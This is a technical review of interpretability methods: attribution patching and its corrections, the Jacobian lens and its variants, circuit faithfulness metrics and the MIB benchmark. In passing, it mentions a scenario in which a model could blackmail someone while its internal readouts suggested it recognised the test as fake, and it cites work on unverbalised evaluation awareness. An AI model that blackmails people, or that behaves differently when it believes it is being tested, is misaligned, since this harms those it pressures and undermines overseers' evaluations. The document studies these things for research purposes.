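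Errors in attribution patching can change which heads a circuit includes. On 50 indirect object prompts in GPT-2 small, head 4.11 had an exact effect of 0.765, the seventh largest. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th, which would exclude it from a circuit of 26 heads. The correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The head's reliability score was 1.32, well above the threshold.

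Zhang and Wang also describe computing the correction for all components together, which is fast but reintroduces errors from interactions between components. In the AND network, denoising either component alone has no effect, so the linear estimate of 0 is correct, but the joint calculation adds ½ to each component's estimate. Correcting the estimate for an isolated patch generally requires a separate calculation for each component, and exact patching may then be just as fast.

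### Corrections from exact measurements

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, by Zhang, Wang and a third researcher, takes a more direct approach. In an illustrative test on GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error, and components with large errors on one set of prompts tended to have similar errors on another. Patching those four exactly would therefore remove most of the error, but they are hard to find because the largest estimates don't necessarily have the largest errors.

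On a single prompt, Zhang and colleagues make 256 exact measurements per layer. They measure 64 neurons chosen from across the range of estimates and add the median error to every unmeasured estimate. This correction is useful because many errors have the same sign. They use the other 192 measurements on the neurons with the largest estimates.

In Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17–26% compared with using the same computing time only to exactly patch the neurons with the largest estimates. But the 64 neurons must be representative. When Zhang and colleagues instead adjusted the rest by the median error of the neurons with the largest estimates, the average error nearly doubled on two of the three Gemma tasks.

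They also timed several alternatives on a factual task. Error here is the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the absolute exact effects. Each method except those in the first and last rows measured or corrected 256 neurons per layer.

| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.83% | 0.28 |
| AtP\* plus exact patches | 1.72% | 2.69 |
| One-step second-order correction | 1.76% | 18.70 |
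| Four-step second-order correction | 1.76% | 131.57 |
| Gradients at four points on each neuron's path | 1.76% | 73.31 |
| Exact patches plus median shift | 1.23% | 1.30 |
| Exact patches of all 14,336 neurons | 0% | 53.43 |

The four-step correction of 256 neurons took more than twice as long as patching all 14,336 exactly, because an exact patch needs only a forward pass, while these corrections need several forward and backward passes for each neuron. They aren't worth using on a layer like this, where plain attribution patching is already accurate and exact patches are comparatively fast.

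Errors that recur across prompts distort averages more, because they don't cancel out. Zhang and colleagues estimated each attention head's recurring error from 1,600 exact patches over 50 prompts, then used it to correct average effects on 100 new prompts. For factual recall, this reduced the error by 75% in Qwen3-8B and 79% in Qwen2.5-7B, although they had measured fewer than a fifth of the heads.

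For indirect objects in Qwen2.5-7B, the same procedure increased the error by 52%, probably because it measured the heads with the largest estimates on each prompt. Each head's measured errors therefore came from prompts where its estimate was unusually large. Measuring each head on randomly selected prompts would avoid this bias, but would use more of the exact patches on heads with small effects.

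### Agreement depends on the model

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) compared attribution patching with exact patching in two robot-control models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They altered the instructions in five ways, such as replacing words with synonyms or swapping "left" and "right". They scored each patch by how far the predicted movement was from a recorded demonstration.

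The Pearson correlation between attribution patching and exact patching was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but only 0.089 in π0.5. When the instruction reversed a direction in π0.5, attribution patching gave small positive effects, about 0.0002 to 0.0013, at four layers where exact patching gave clearly negative effects, as low as −0.35. Leaving out the reversed directions raised the correlation only to 0.097, so these cases don't explain the whole disagreement.

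Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that nonlinear effects build up over the later layers, which fits their finding that the estimates for π0.5 were often too small in early layers. But the two models differ in many ways, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference matters. In practice, good agreement between gradient estimates and exact patches in one model is weak evidence of good agreement in another, even if both models do the same job.

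They also used the attribution results to choose which layers to patch exactly. This is a sensible way to catch false positives, but it can miss layers that matter despite low estimates. A better check would include a random sample of low-scoring components.

Even perfect agreement would only show that the estimate reproduces the exact patch. Zhang and colleagues note that exact effects depend on the chosen intervention and output metric. An estimate that matches them is also affected by any problem with the prompt pair, the direction of the patch or the unnatural state the patch creates.

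In the AND network, A × B is linear in A when B is fixed, so the gradient estimate for a single patch is always exactly right. But like exact denoising, it misses both components.

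## The Jacobian lens as an averaged causal readout

Attribution patching uses a gradient to estimate how a patch would change one score on one prompt. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses the same kind of derivative to estimate which words an activation makes the network more likely to produce. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Given an activation from a middle layer, the J-lens returns a ranked list of tokens, without requiring a second prompt or a chosen answer. For the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the list at "sushi" can include "Japan", which is in neither the prompt nor the answer.

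### From a small patch to a list of words

Suppose we patch the residual stream h at layer ℓ and position t by adding a small vector δ. The final residual stream at position t′ then changes by approximately

(∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t) · δ

The part in brackets is a Jacobian, a matrix with the slope of every output number with respect to every input number. The smaller the patch, the better this approximation, so the Jacobian describes patching in the limit of very small changes. Building and using the lens takes three steps:

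1. Run ordinary text through the network, and compute the Jacobian from layer ℓ at position t to the final layer at the same position and at every later one.
2. Average these matrices over starting positions, end positions and prompts: J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t.
3. To read a new activation, multiply it by J_ℓ, then apply the network's own final normalisation and its unembedding matrix W_U, which converts the final residual stream into logits:

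lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist described in 2020, leaves out J_ℓ and applies the normalisation and W_U directly to h. As *U-Space* (2026) points out, this amounts to assuming that the layers in between do nothing. Suppose the residual stream has two entries, which give the logits for "sushi" and "Japan", and the later layers add three times the first entry to the second. For the activation (1, 0), the logit lens ranks "sushi" first. Multiplying by the Jacobian gives (1, 3), so the J-lens ranks "Japan" first.

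Each token also has its own direction in the layer that researchers are reading. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes it as

d_ℓ(w) = J_ℓᵀ Γᵀ u_w

where u_w is the row of W_U for token w and Γ is the learned scaling in the final normalisation. The lens ranks tokens by the inner product of d_ℓ(w) and h. The same direction can therefore serve to detect a word in an activation, remove it, or swap it for another.

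### How the average differs from a patch

A readout isn't the effect of any actual patch. The lens multiplies the average slope by the whole activation, as if a researcher had patched that activation into a run where it was zero, which is rarely a small change. The slope is also averaged over other texts. In the AND network, whose output is A × B, the slope with respect to A is B. If B is 1 in one context out of ten, the average slope is 0.1. But patching A from 0 to 1 changes the output by 1 in that context and by 0 in the other nine, so 0.1 is wrong in all ten.

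The averaging is meant to separate what an activation generally disposes the network to output from the activation's role in a particular prompt. Patching is usually supposed to measure that role, so a J-lens readout and a patching result can disagree even when both are correct.

Linearity alone doesn't cause the disagreement. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) shows that a linear map can reproduce a language model's output almost exactly for a single input. That map changes with the input, whereas the J-lens uses one matrix per layer for every input. A map that reproduces an output also may not predict how a patch would change it.

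*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) works out when the average slope is a good summary. It uses a known theorem that if the activations follow a Gaussian distribution, the average Jacobian equals the slope of the best straight-line fit from activations to outputs. For other distributions, the two can differ. For example, if a ReLU receives either −2 or +2, it outputs 0 or 2, and its slope is 0 or 1. The best line through the two points has a slope of 0.5, however often each input occurs. The average slope is also 0.5 if the inputs are equally common, but it falls to 0.1 if +2 occurs only once in ten times.

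In Qwen3-8B, the errors from curvature and from non-Gaussian activations were both smaller in layers closer to the output. Yan and colleagues use this to explain why the J-lens does badly in early layers. Their measure of total error is questionable, since it adds a squared error in the output to a squared error in the slope, which are in different units. The proof also treats the output as a function of one activation, but the output depends on activations at other positions as well. If those are correlated with it, the slope of a fitted line will include some of their effect, while the Jacobian is calculated with them held fixed.

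Neel Nanda, who co-wrote both guides to activation patching mentioned earlier, considers this difference an advantage. Nanda reviewed the method at Anthropic's request in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*. The tuned lens, an older method, fits a linear regression from a middle layer to the final one. According to Nanda, the regression picks up associations that the later layers have yet to compute, while the Jacobian mostly reflects what is already there. Nanda says the J-lens works much better than the tuned lens. A large gap in performance would be surprising if the average Jacobian were nearly the same as the best linear fit in real networks, although the J-lens also differs by including later positions.

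### Swapping and ablating directions

Reading "Japan" from an activation doesn't prove that the network uses it, so Gurnee and colleagues also intervened on the directions from the lens. These interventions are ordinary patches in specific prompts. They test whether the network uses the directions in those prompts, which the average doesn't establish.

The strongest results involve intermediate steps. To complete "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", a model might first identify France and then recall Paris. Swapping the direction for the unstated country changes the final answer. Nanda notes that swapping the intermediate was significantly more effective in the middle layers than swapping the answer's direction. This counts against the explanation that the country swap changes the answer directly, through a general French direction shared by "France" and "Paris". If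 that were the case, the two swaps should work about equally well.

In another experiment, an intervention on a planned rhyme determined whether a line of verse ended in "the coming fight" or "the morning light", so it also changed the word before the rhyme. In multi-step arithmetic, the intermediate results became readable in separate bands of layers, in the order a person would calculate them. Gurnee and colleagues found the same bands using directions computed by subtracting average activations, which is useful corroboration because that method doesn't involve the Jacobian.

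Interventions are less informative when the model writes freely afterward. In a scenario where a model could blackmail someone, the readouts included words about the situation being fake. Ablating the directions for these words also makes the model less likely to write them, and what it writes affects what it does next. Nanda suspects that banning the words from the output might have had a substantial effect too.

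Errors in the directions also matter more for interventions than for reading. For example, if the lens's direction for a concept had a cosine similarity of 0.7 (an invented figure) with the direction the network really uses, ablating the lens's direction would remove only 0.7², or 49%, of the component along the real one. The lens would no longer detect the concept, though about half of it would remain. Subtracting more than the full amount can compensate, but it also adds more of whatever else the inaccurate direction contains.

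Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia encountered this in Qwen 3.6 27B. On ambiguous sentences, the readouts included Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean". Ablating the directions for these tokens had little effect, but pushing the activations against those directions made the model less likely to recognise puns, rhymes and wordplay. They used the strongest push that kept the text coherent, and scored only answers that were coherent and on topic. This is decent evidence of a causal role, but such a strong push could damage the model in ways that those checks don't detect. They used only two prompts per category, with 50 responses to each.

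### Prompts and source positions

Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 prompts. According to Nanda, their own comparisons found that 10 prompts worked almost as well and that even one gave respectable results. Using fewer prompts saves a lot of computation, because each prompt needs one backward pass per entry of the residual stream. With 4,096 entries, 10 prompts take about 41,000 passes and 1,000 prompts take about 4.1 million. Nanda's team used 25 prompts for their main replication and only four to fit a lens for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, which took about an hour on eight H200 graphics processors.

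So few prompts may be enough partly because each contains many pairs of positions. A 128-token prompt has 8,256 pairs in which the end position is the same as or later than the starting position. These pairs are far from independent, since they all come from one text, but they give the average much more data than the number of prompts suggests.

Using more prompts doesn't help if some positions distort the average in every prompt. Suppose a slope is 1 at 90% of positions and −20 at the rest. The average is −1.1, which has the wrong sign for most positions, and more prompts would only give a more precise estimate of −1.1. The first few tokens of a text are known to cause this kind of distortion because their activations tend to be extremely large. Nanda's team skipped the first four tokens. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a public collection of fitted lenses, uses the same cutoff.

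The J++ lens selects positions more systematically. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, cluster the activations at each layer, fit a separate Jacobian to each cluster, and combine the Jacobians using learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly exclude clusters that give poor readouts. The result is still a single matrix per layer. In their tests, it revealed intermediate steps more reliably than the J-lens.

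The J++ lens also changes the backward pass and filters out spurious tokens afterwards, so clustering alone doesn't explain that advantage. Ayonrinde and Lindsey present the work as a preliminary update. Because of the selection, the matrix estimates an activation's average effect over positions that make the readouts look right, rather than over ordinary text. That is sensible for finding hidden concepts, but a researcher can't then cite the good readouts as evidence that the plain average works.

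### The future window

The J-lens includes effects on later positions because models often compute information before using it. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a model can recall basketball at "Jordan", though "basketball" is an unlikely next word. The logit lens decodes the activation as if it were about to produce the next token. According to Nanda, versions of the J-lens restricted to a single target token did only slightly better than the logit lens in the quantitative tests by Gurnee and colleagues, and most of the full J-lens's advantage over the logit lens came from including later tokens. Gurnee and colleagues still thought the restricted versions gave better readouts in the earlier of the useful layers.

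These later tokens come from the existing text, as in teacher forcing, so the window excludes effects that depend on the network generating different tokens.

Yan and colleagues measured how much each pair of positions contributes. They define the energy of a pair as the squared size of its Jacobian:

E(t, t′) = ‖∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t‖²

A small share of position pairs had most of the energy, and the concentration increased in later layers. Some of these high-energy pairs linked a position to itself or a close neighbour, and others involved a few special positions that affected many later ones or were affected by many earlier ones. Although the formula covers every later position, the average therefore mostly reflects short distances and a few unusual tokens.

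They then rebuilt the lens for Qwen3-8B from different subsets of pairs, using the same 200 texts each time. The table shows averages over six tasks. The middle column is the number of consecutive layers, counting back from the output, in which the lens's top token was the actual next token. The last column is the number of combinations of layer and position where a known intermediate concept was among the lens's top ten tokens.

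| Pairs used | Layers with the right next token | Readouts containing the concept |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.94 | 18.71 |
| Top 50% by energy | 0.98 | 18.60 |
| Top 20% | 1.00 | 22.14 |
| Top 10% | 1.00 | 22.00 |
| Top 1% | 0.98 | 16.45 |
| Same position only | 1.00 | 17.07 |
| Later positions only | 0.63 | 15.02 |

Keeping the top 20% raised the count of concepts by 18%, but on questions that need two steps of recall, the count fell slightly, from 16.58 to 16.35. Those questions also depended most on the future window. Using only later positions gave 16.75, as good as using all pairs, while using only the same position gave 13.28. For misspelled words, the same position did better, with 16.11 against 10.78 for later positions. This makes sense, since a model can correct a typo at the position where it occurs but needs an intermediate fact at later ones.

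The energy filter keeps the largest Jacobians, while the J++ lens discards noisy ones. These methods don't necessarily conflict, even though noisy gradients are often large, because the J++ lens selects by the quality of the readouts and not by size. The drop when Yan and colleagues kept only the top 1% could mean that some of the very largest Jacobians are unhelpful, but using so few pairs could also make the average less stable.

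### Early layers

Gurnee and colleagues found that the J-lens works best between about 38% and 92% of the way through the network. They call the contents of these layers a workspace, after a neuroscientific theory of consciousness. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) discuss this theory in commentaries published by Anthropic.

Later studies have adopted this range. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tests whether readouts predict a model's hidden behaviour, averaging them over layers 24 to 58 of the 63 layers with a lens. *U-Space* reads a single layer two-thirds of the way through each model. Fixing the layers in advance avoids selection bias, but a range found in one model may not suit another. When Nanda's team looked for the same boundaries in Qwen 3.6 27B, the useful layers seemed to form two or three overlapping bands.

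The R-lens shows that early layers contain at least some concepts that the network could put into words, even though the J-lens gives poor readouts there. The R-lens differs from the J-lens only in using RelP's rules in the backward pass. The network's activations stay the same, so any difference in the readouts comes from the matrix.

| Token in the prompt | Concept | R-lens | J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
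| "sushi" | Japan | layer 2 | layer 14 |
| "Jordan" | basketball | layer 4 | layer 20 |
| "aganst" | against | layer 4 | never at this token |

These are selected examples, but the R-lens also did better on average across five kinds of prompt in every model tested except the smallest in each of the two architectures. Its advantage grew with model size and was largest in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters.

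An early readout could still be a mere association, since the vector for "sushi" may resemble the one for "Japan" before the model has started to answer the question. The R-lens's developers tested for this by ablating the directions for intermediate concepts on 30 two-step questions, sampling eight answers to each. Ablating the R-lens directions in all layers reduced accuracy more than ablating the J-lens or logit lens directions in nearly every model. Ablating only the first half of the layers gave the same result except in two of the smaller models. With only 30 questions, small differences between lenses could easily be chance, but the pattern across models suggests that the network uses at least some of what the R-lens finds early.

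The R-lens can't be interpreted exactly as an infinitesimal patch, because its coefficients are not true derivatives. But it may approximate full patches better than the Jacobian lens does, since RelP usually agreed with full patches better than ordinary gradients did on single prompts.

### Replications in other models

An independent test on GPT-2 found no benefit from the J-lens. The logit lens was better at recovering the model's own top next token at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. At the remaining layer, the two lenses were practically tied, with median ranks of 220 and 221.

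The J-lens also did worse at predicting the next five tokens of the text, a task where its wider window should have helped. In GPT-2 small, it gave them probabilities thousands of times lower.

The test used only 30 texts to fit the lens and 60 prompts to score it. The small number of fitting texts probably doesn't explain the J-lens's loss, since using 150 changed almost nothing and 10 were nearly enough for Gurnee and colleagues. A coding error is also unlikely, because replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix reproduced the logit lens exactly, and the computed slopes matched the effects of tiny real changes. Skipping the first 32 tokens improved the average median rank in early layers from 8,320 to 408, but the J-lens still lost at every layer.

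The choice of models and scores matters more. The logit lens is known to work unusually well on GPT-2, and both models tested are tiny by current standards, with 124 million and 355 million parameters. Recovering the next token is also the task that suits the logit lens best. The test didn't check whether the J-lens finds unspoken intermediate concepts, which is the main reason to use it. The results are good evidence that the J-lens isn't a better logit lens for every model and purpose, but weak evidence about the larger models it was designed for.

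The same test also showed that a lens can score well without reading anything from the activation. With all but the largest 1% of the entries in J_ℓ set to zero, the J-lens appeared to win at 7 of 11 layers. But across all 60 prompts, its top token was always one of the same nine, all generic filler such as commas. Common tokens are often right, so a lens that ignores the activation can still rank the correct token fairly high. Researchers need to look at the tokens themselves, or use tasks where the concept is absent from the text. WorkspaceBench is a benchmark designed for this family of methods, and *the logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026) recommends it for its account of what a lens should be able to do.

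Nanda's team had more success with Qwen 3.6 27B, though the results were mixed:

- On typos and on prompts in other languages, they replicated the findings. For the languages, this included the interventions.
- On passages that hint at an unnamed concept, the scores were low. Nanda still counts this as a success because the dataset accepted only one answer and other relevant words ranked high.
- On two-step facts, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate, the opposite of the original result.
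- On poetry and arithmetic, the replication failed.

Nanda concludes that the core claims replicated, and attributes the failures to possible mistakes by the team or to a weaker model. Both explanations are plausible, and the team had to create new datasets. But the tasks that didn't replicate (poetry, arithmetic and two-step facts) provided the most convincing causal evidence in the original work. The Qwen results are better evidence that the lens can read concepts than that models compute with the directions it finds.

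A smaller project, *JLence*, reimplemented the method for Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models with up to 9 billion parameters. Its Jacobians matched the measured effects of small changes to within about 1–2%. This check confirms the derivative but does not measure the error from averaging or from larger changes.

Even a perfect average would miss some concepts, because each direction belongs to a single token. Many models split 22 into two digits, so they have no single token for an intermediate result of 22. Nanda therefore recommends using the J-lens to suggest hypotheses about a model's behaviour, and expects it to miss concepts and produce many false positives. Exact patches can then test whether a suggested concept affects the model's answer to a particular prompt.

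## Faithfulness scores for circuits

Patches and gradient estimates mostly score components one at a time. To show that a group of components, called a circuit, is the mechanism behind a behaviour, researchers have to test the group together. They keep the circuit, ablate the rest of the network, and compare the output with the full network's. The circuit is faithful if the two outputs are close.

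Most recent work defines a circuit by its edges. An edge is a connection through which one component reads another's output from the residual stream. Hanna and colleagues score a circuit by running the network on the clean input while controlling what each component v reads from each earlier component u:

input to v = Σᵤ [i · z(u) + (1 − i) · z′(u)]

Here i is 1 if the edge from u to v is in the circuit and 0 if it isn't, z(u) is the output of u in the current run, and z′(u) is its output on the corrupted input. The result is the clean run if the circuit contains every edge and the corrupted run if it contains none.

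The most common score is a ratio of the same form as normalised recovery:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Faithfulness can be calculated as (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)), where m is the metric, usually the logit difference, C is the circuit, N is the full network, and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. Some researchers leave out m(∅) and divide m(C) by m(N). If the logit difference is +4 for the full network, +3 for the circuit and −3 for the fully ablated network, the first formula gives 6/7, or about 0.86, and the second gives 0.75.

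The other common score is the average KL divergence between the two outputs:

E[KL(p_N(· | x) ‖ p_C(· | x))]

A perfect circuit scores 0, but there is no upper limit, and it is hard to judge an imperfect circuit from the number alone. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, for example, 75 circuits had divergences between 0.21 and 0.71, and all but two kept at least 80% of the network's accuracy.

Like normalised recovery, the ratio can rise above 1 if the circuit omits components that oppose the right answer. A score below 0 means the circuit favours the right answer even less than the fully ablated network does. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) treats negative scores as real reversals of behaviour and reports them with their sign. It calls a score invalid only if the clean and corrupted outputs are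 nearly equal or in the wrong order.

### Completeness and minimality

A circuit is complete if it includes every component that contributes to the behaviour, including those that work against it. It is minimal if it contains nothing unnecessary. These goals can conflict, as in the OR network, whose output is 1 if either A or B is 1. A circuit with only A is perfectly faithful and minimal, but it isn't complete. Removing A changes the circuit's output to 0 but leaves the full network's output at 1. A circuit with both A and B is complete, but removing either one alone has no effect, so both would seem unnecessary in a test that removes one component at a time.

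Wang and colleagues, who mapped the indirect object circuit, tested its completeness by removing the same components from the circuit and the full network, then comparing the two. Hanna and colleagues point out that this takes a lot of computation and that nobody knows how best to choose the components to remove. They suspected that one of their own circuits was incomplete. On a task about naming a word's category, a gradient-based circuit reached full faithfulness, but neither of the circuits built from exact patches did. They warn that the gradient-based circuit may have done so by leaving out important heads that lower performance.

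Researchers also test necessity by removing the circuit and keeping the rest. The earlier noising results for GPT-2 small show how far this test can disagree with the faithfulness test. Noising every head lowered the logit difference by 3.68, and noising only the heads outside the indirect object circuit lowered it by 1.44, so the circuit's faithfulness was (3.68 − 1.44) / 3.68, or 0.61. Noising the circuit itself lowered the logit difference by 4.75, which is 1.29 times the effect of noising every head. The circuit seems to lack more than a third of the mechanism on the faithfulness test and to account for more than all of it on the necessity test.

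### How the ablation changes the score

In 2024 it was already clear that published faithfulness scores were hard to compare. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, listed six choices that researchers make when they ablate part of a network:

- how finely to divide the network (into layers, heads, neurons or smaller features);
- whether to ablate components, edges, or whole paths from input to output;
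- whether to insert zeros, a mean, noise, or values from another input;
- whether to treat token positions separately;
- whether to use noising or denoising;
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it.

In a comparison of seven well-known studies, no two had made all six choices the same way. Some of the differences affect what a score means. If a researcher restores the circuit's clean activations in a corrupted run, the clean signal can leave the circuit and reach the output along other edges. If they instead corrupt everything outside the circuit in a clean run, the clean signal can travel only through the circuit, which is a stricter test of whether the circuit is enough.

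Their main case study was the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues had reported that it recovered 87% of the logit difference. They got this figure by replacing whole components with their means, computed separately for each token position. Miller and colleagues changed one choice at a time:

- Ablating edges instead of components raised the score substantially.
- Using values from another prompt instead of means lowered it, though the drop was statistically significant only when they ablated components.
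- Ablating at every token position lowered it.
- Using more prompts to compute the means raised it.
- Averaging the percentages for individual prompts, instead of dividing the average logit differences, raised it.

Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. Ablating edges at specific token positions, the combination closest to the circuit that Wang and colleagues described, gave a median score well over 100%. Prompts that mentioned the right name second scored consistently higher than those that mentioned it first.

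Even with a fixed method, scores varied widely between prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers were in the tens of thousands of percent. The outliers aren't very worrying, since the ratio becomes very large when the full network scores the right name only slightly above the wrong one. The wide middle range is a bigger problem, because it means the circuit matches the network on average but not on many individual prompts.

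Scores for two other circuits also depended on the method. One circuit completes Python docstrings in a small attention-only model. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges, it scored much higher with mean values than with values from another prompt. When they restricted it to its published token positions, its scores were low, which suggests that important computation happens at other positions.

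The other circuit recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. When the ablation used values from another prompt, the circuit's accuracy was 0%, worse than guessing. The other prompt always named an athlete from a different sport, so the ablation added evidence for a wrong answer as well as removing evidence for the right one. When the ablation used mean values, even the fully ablated model got about a third of the answers right, as expected from guessing. Miller and colleagues note that the original study of this circuit was only meant to locate where recall happens, so the low score doesn't refute its claim.

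The choice of ablation can even determine which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues showed this with a tiny transformer compiled from a short program rather than trained. At each position, it outputs the proportion of earlier characters that are "x". One of its edges carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input, so replacing that edge's activation with one from another input has no effect. Replacing it with zeros, however, breaks the program. The edge therefore belongs in the circuit under zero ablation but not under resample ablation.

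An earlier study tested three circuit-finding methods against the zero-ablation circuit and found that they missed some edges. After Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work with edges, all three perfectly recovered the resample-ablation circuit.

They conclude that a circuit for a task is undefined until the researcher has chosen an ablation. They recommend replacing activations with zeros if the circuit should include the mechanism that decides to output a name, and with means if the researcher is studying only the choice between names. Different replacement values can therefore legitimately give different scores, but this doesn't justify every difference. A score that changes with the number of prompts used to compute the means is imprecise, because nobody wants to know how well a circuit works with means over exactly seven prompts.

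### Overlap with a known circuit

Before faithfulness tests were common, researchers often judged a circuit-finding method by how many components or edges its circuits shared with circuits found by hand. Attribution patching does well by this standard. Hanna and colleagues tested on six tasks in GPT-2 small whether its circuits are also faithful. They wanted circuits that recovered at least 85% of the network's performance with 1–2% of its edges.

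On subject-verb agreement, the circuits from plain attribution patching were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. Hanna and colleagues removed many of the selected heads because they had no incoming edges in the circuit and so received only corrupted input. This left the circuits of 100 or 200 edges empty. Attribution patching had given too low a score to the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP block, which is essential for this task. EAP-IG and exact patching both gave that edge a high score.

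Overlap can't reveal this problem because it gives every edge equal weight. If a mechanism is a chain of ten edges and a circuit contains nine of them, the overlap is 90% but the faithfulness may be 0.

Hanna and colleagues also ran each task's circuit on the other tasks. Across pairs of tasks, faithfulness correlated with the overlap in components (0.86) and in edges (0.83). These correlations are high partly because circuits with almost nothing in common rarely work on each other's tasks. Moderate overlap predicted faithfulness much less reliably. The circuits for naming a word's category and for naming a capital's country had a component overlap of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, but the capitals circuit had only 0.2 on categories. Two circuits for comparing numbers had a similar overlap of 0.64, and each worked well on the other's task.

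The category circuit was much larger than the others, which probably helped it work on several tasks. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it can't predict a difference like 0.61 versus 0.2.

### The MIB benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark with two tracks. One compares circuit-finding methods under fixed conditions, and the other tests methods for locating individual variables. The circuit track covers indirect object identification, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions at two levels of difficulty. It uses four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B, and pairs every prompt with a fixed corrupted version. Researchers can train their methods on public examples, but the leaderboard uses a private test set. For indirect object identification, this set contains names and objects that don't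 appear in the public training or test data.

A method submits a ranking of edges or a series of circuits, and the benchmark measures faithfulness at ten sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the network's edges. If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit with a proportion k of the edges, the two scores are

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. A method whose circuits are perfectly faithful at every size has a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0. Suppose another method leaves out opposing components, so its circuits have a faithfulness of 1.3 at every size up to 50% of the edges. Its CPR is about 1.22, which is better than the perfect method's, but its CMD is about 0.22, which is worse. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025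 Shared Task* (2025) suggests using CPR to find components that help performance, and CMD to explain everything the model does on the task, including unwanted behaviour.

Both scores depend mostly on large circuits, because half of the area lies between 50% and 100% of the edges. If a method's circuits recover nothing until they include the whole network, its CMD is about 0.75, roughly the same as for random rankings. If its circuits are useless below 1% of the edges but perfect from there on, its CMD is less than 0.01. CMD therefore hardly distinguishes a method that needs 325 edges in GPT-2 small from one that needs 32, although the smaller circuit would be far easier to study.

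The table shows some of the CMD scores in the original benchmark. All of these methods except the random one used corrupted prompts to find their circuits.

| Method | GPT-2 small, names | Qwen-2.5-0.5B, names | Llama-3.1-8B, names | Llama, easy science | Llama, hard science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of edges | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | – |
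| Attribution patching of edges | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Attribution patching of components | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

EAP-IG performed best on average. Ranking whole components did badly, at least partly because the benchmark counts all of a component's outgoing edges toward the circuit's size.

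Exact patching did very well on GPT-2 small but badly on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because the method is slow, so they had to use fewer examples, and because it tests each edge separately, so it can miss interactions. Interactions probably can't explain the whole gap, because attribution patching estimates the same separate effects and did better on Qwen, scoring 0.16 compared with 0.49 for exact patching. The small number of examples seems a more likely cause.

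Newer methods have done better on parts of the benchmark. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that RelP has the best CMD on three of the five Llama tasks and the second-best on the other two. *Slaying the Hydra* (October 2026) compares its own method, JuntaLearner, with Matryoshka Attribution, another recent method. On the benchmark's public test set, Matryoshka Attribution had the higher CPR and JuntaLearner the better CMD. Most of the CPR lead came from the part of the curve above 1. JuntaLearner's developers made this comparison, but splitting the area at 1 is simple arithmetic, and the result supports their view that a CPR lead can reflect overshoot instead of a closer match.

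### Different circuits with the same score

A search can return different circuits that work equally well for the same task, though researchers often speak of *the* circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested this with a copying task. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten distractors, and then the same five words again, and the model should continue with the target. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to very common, and added a mixed control group. They made three datasets for each of the five groups and built a circuit from each dataset in five Pythia models, for a total of 75 circuits.

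The search method ACDC found the circuits by trying to remove each edge in turn and leaving it out if the KL divergence stayed below a threshold. Circuits from the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. In Pythia-1.4B, the largest model, the average Jaccard index was 0.385 within bands and 0.366 between them. Someone who compared only the edges might conclude that the model handles rare and common words differently.

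The circuits' performance doesn't support that conclusion. The researchers started with the edges that appeared in every group's circuits, then added the edges unique to one group. The added edges raised accuracy on the other groups 81–97% as much as on the group they came from. Only 1–2% of the unique edges appeared in all three repetitions. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by at least three of the five groups alone recovered practically all of the circuits' accuracy.

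Even circuits for the same band varied. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21–27% of the edges appeared in all three repetitions, yet each circuit worked almost as well on the datasets used to find the other two as on its own. A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement gave broadly similar results.

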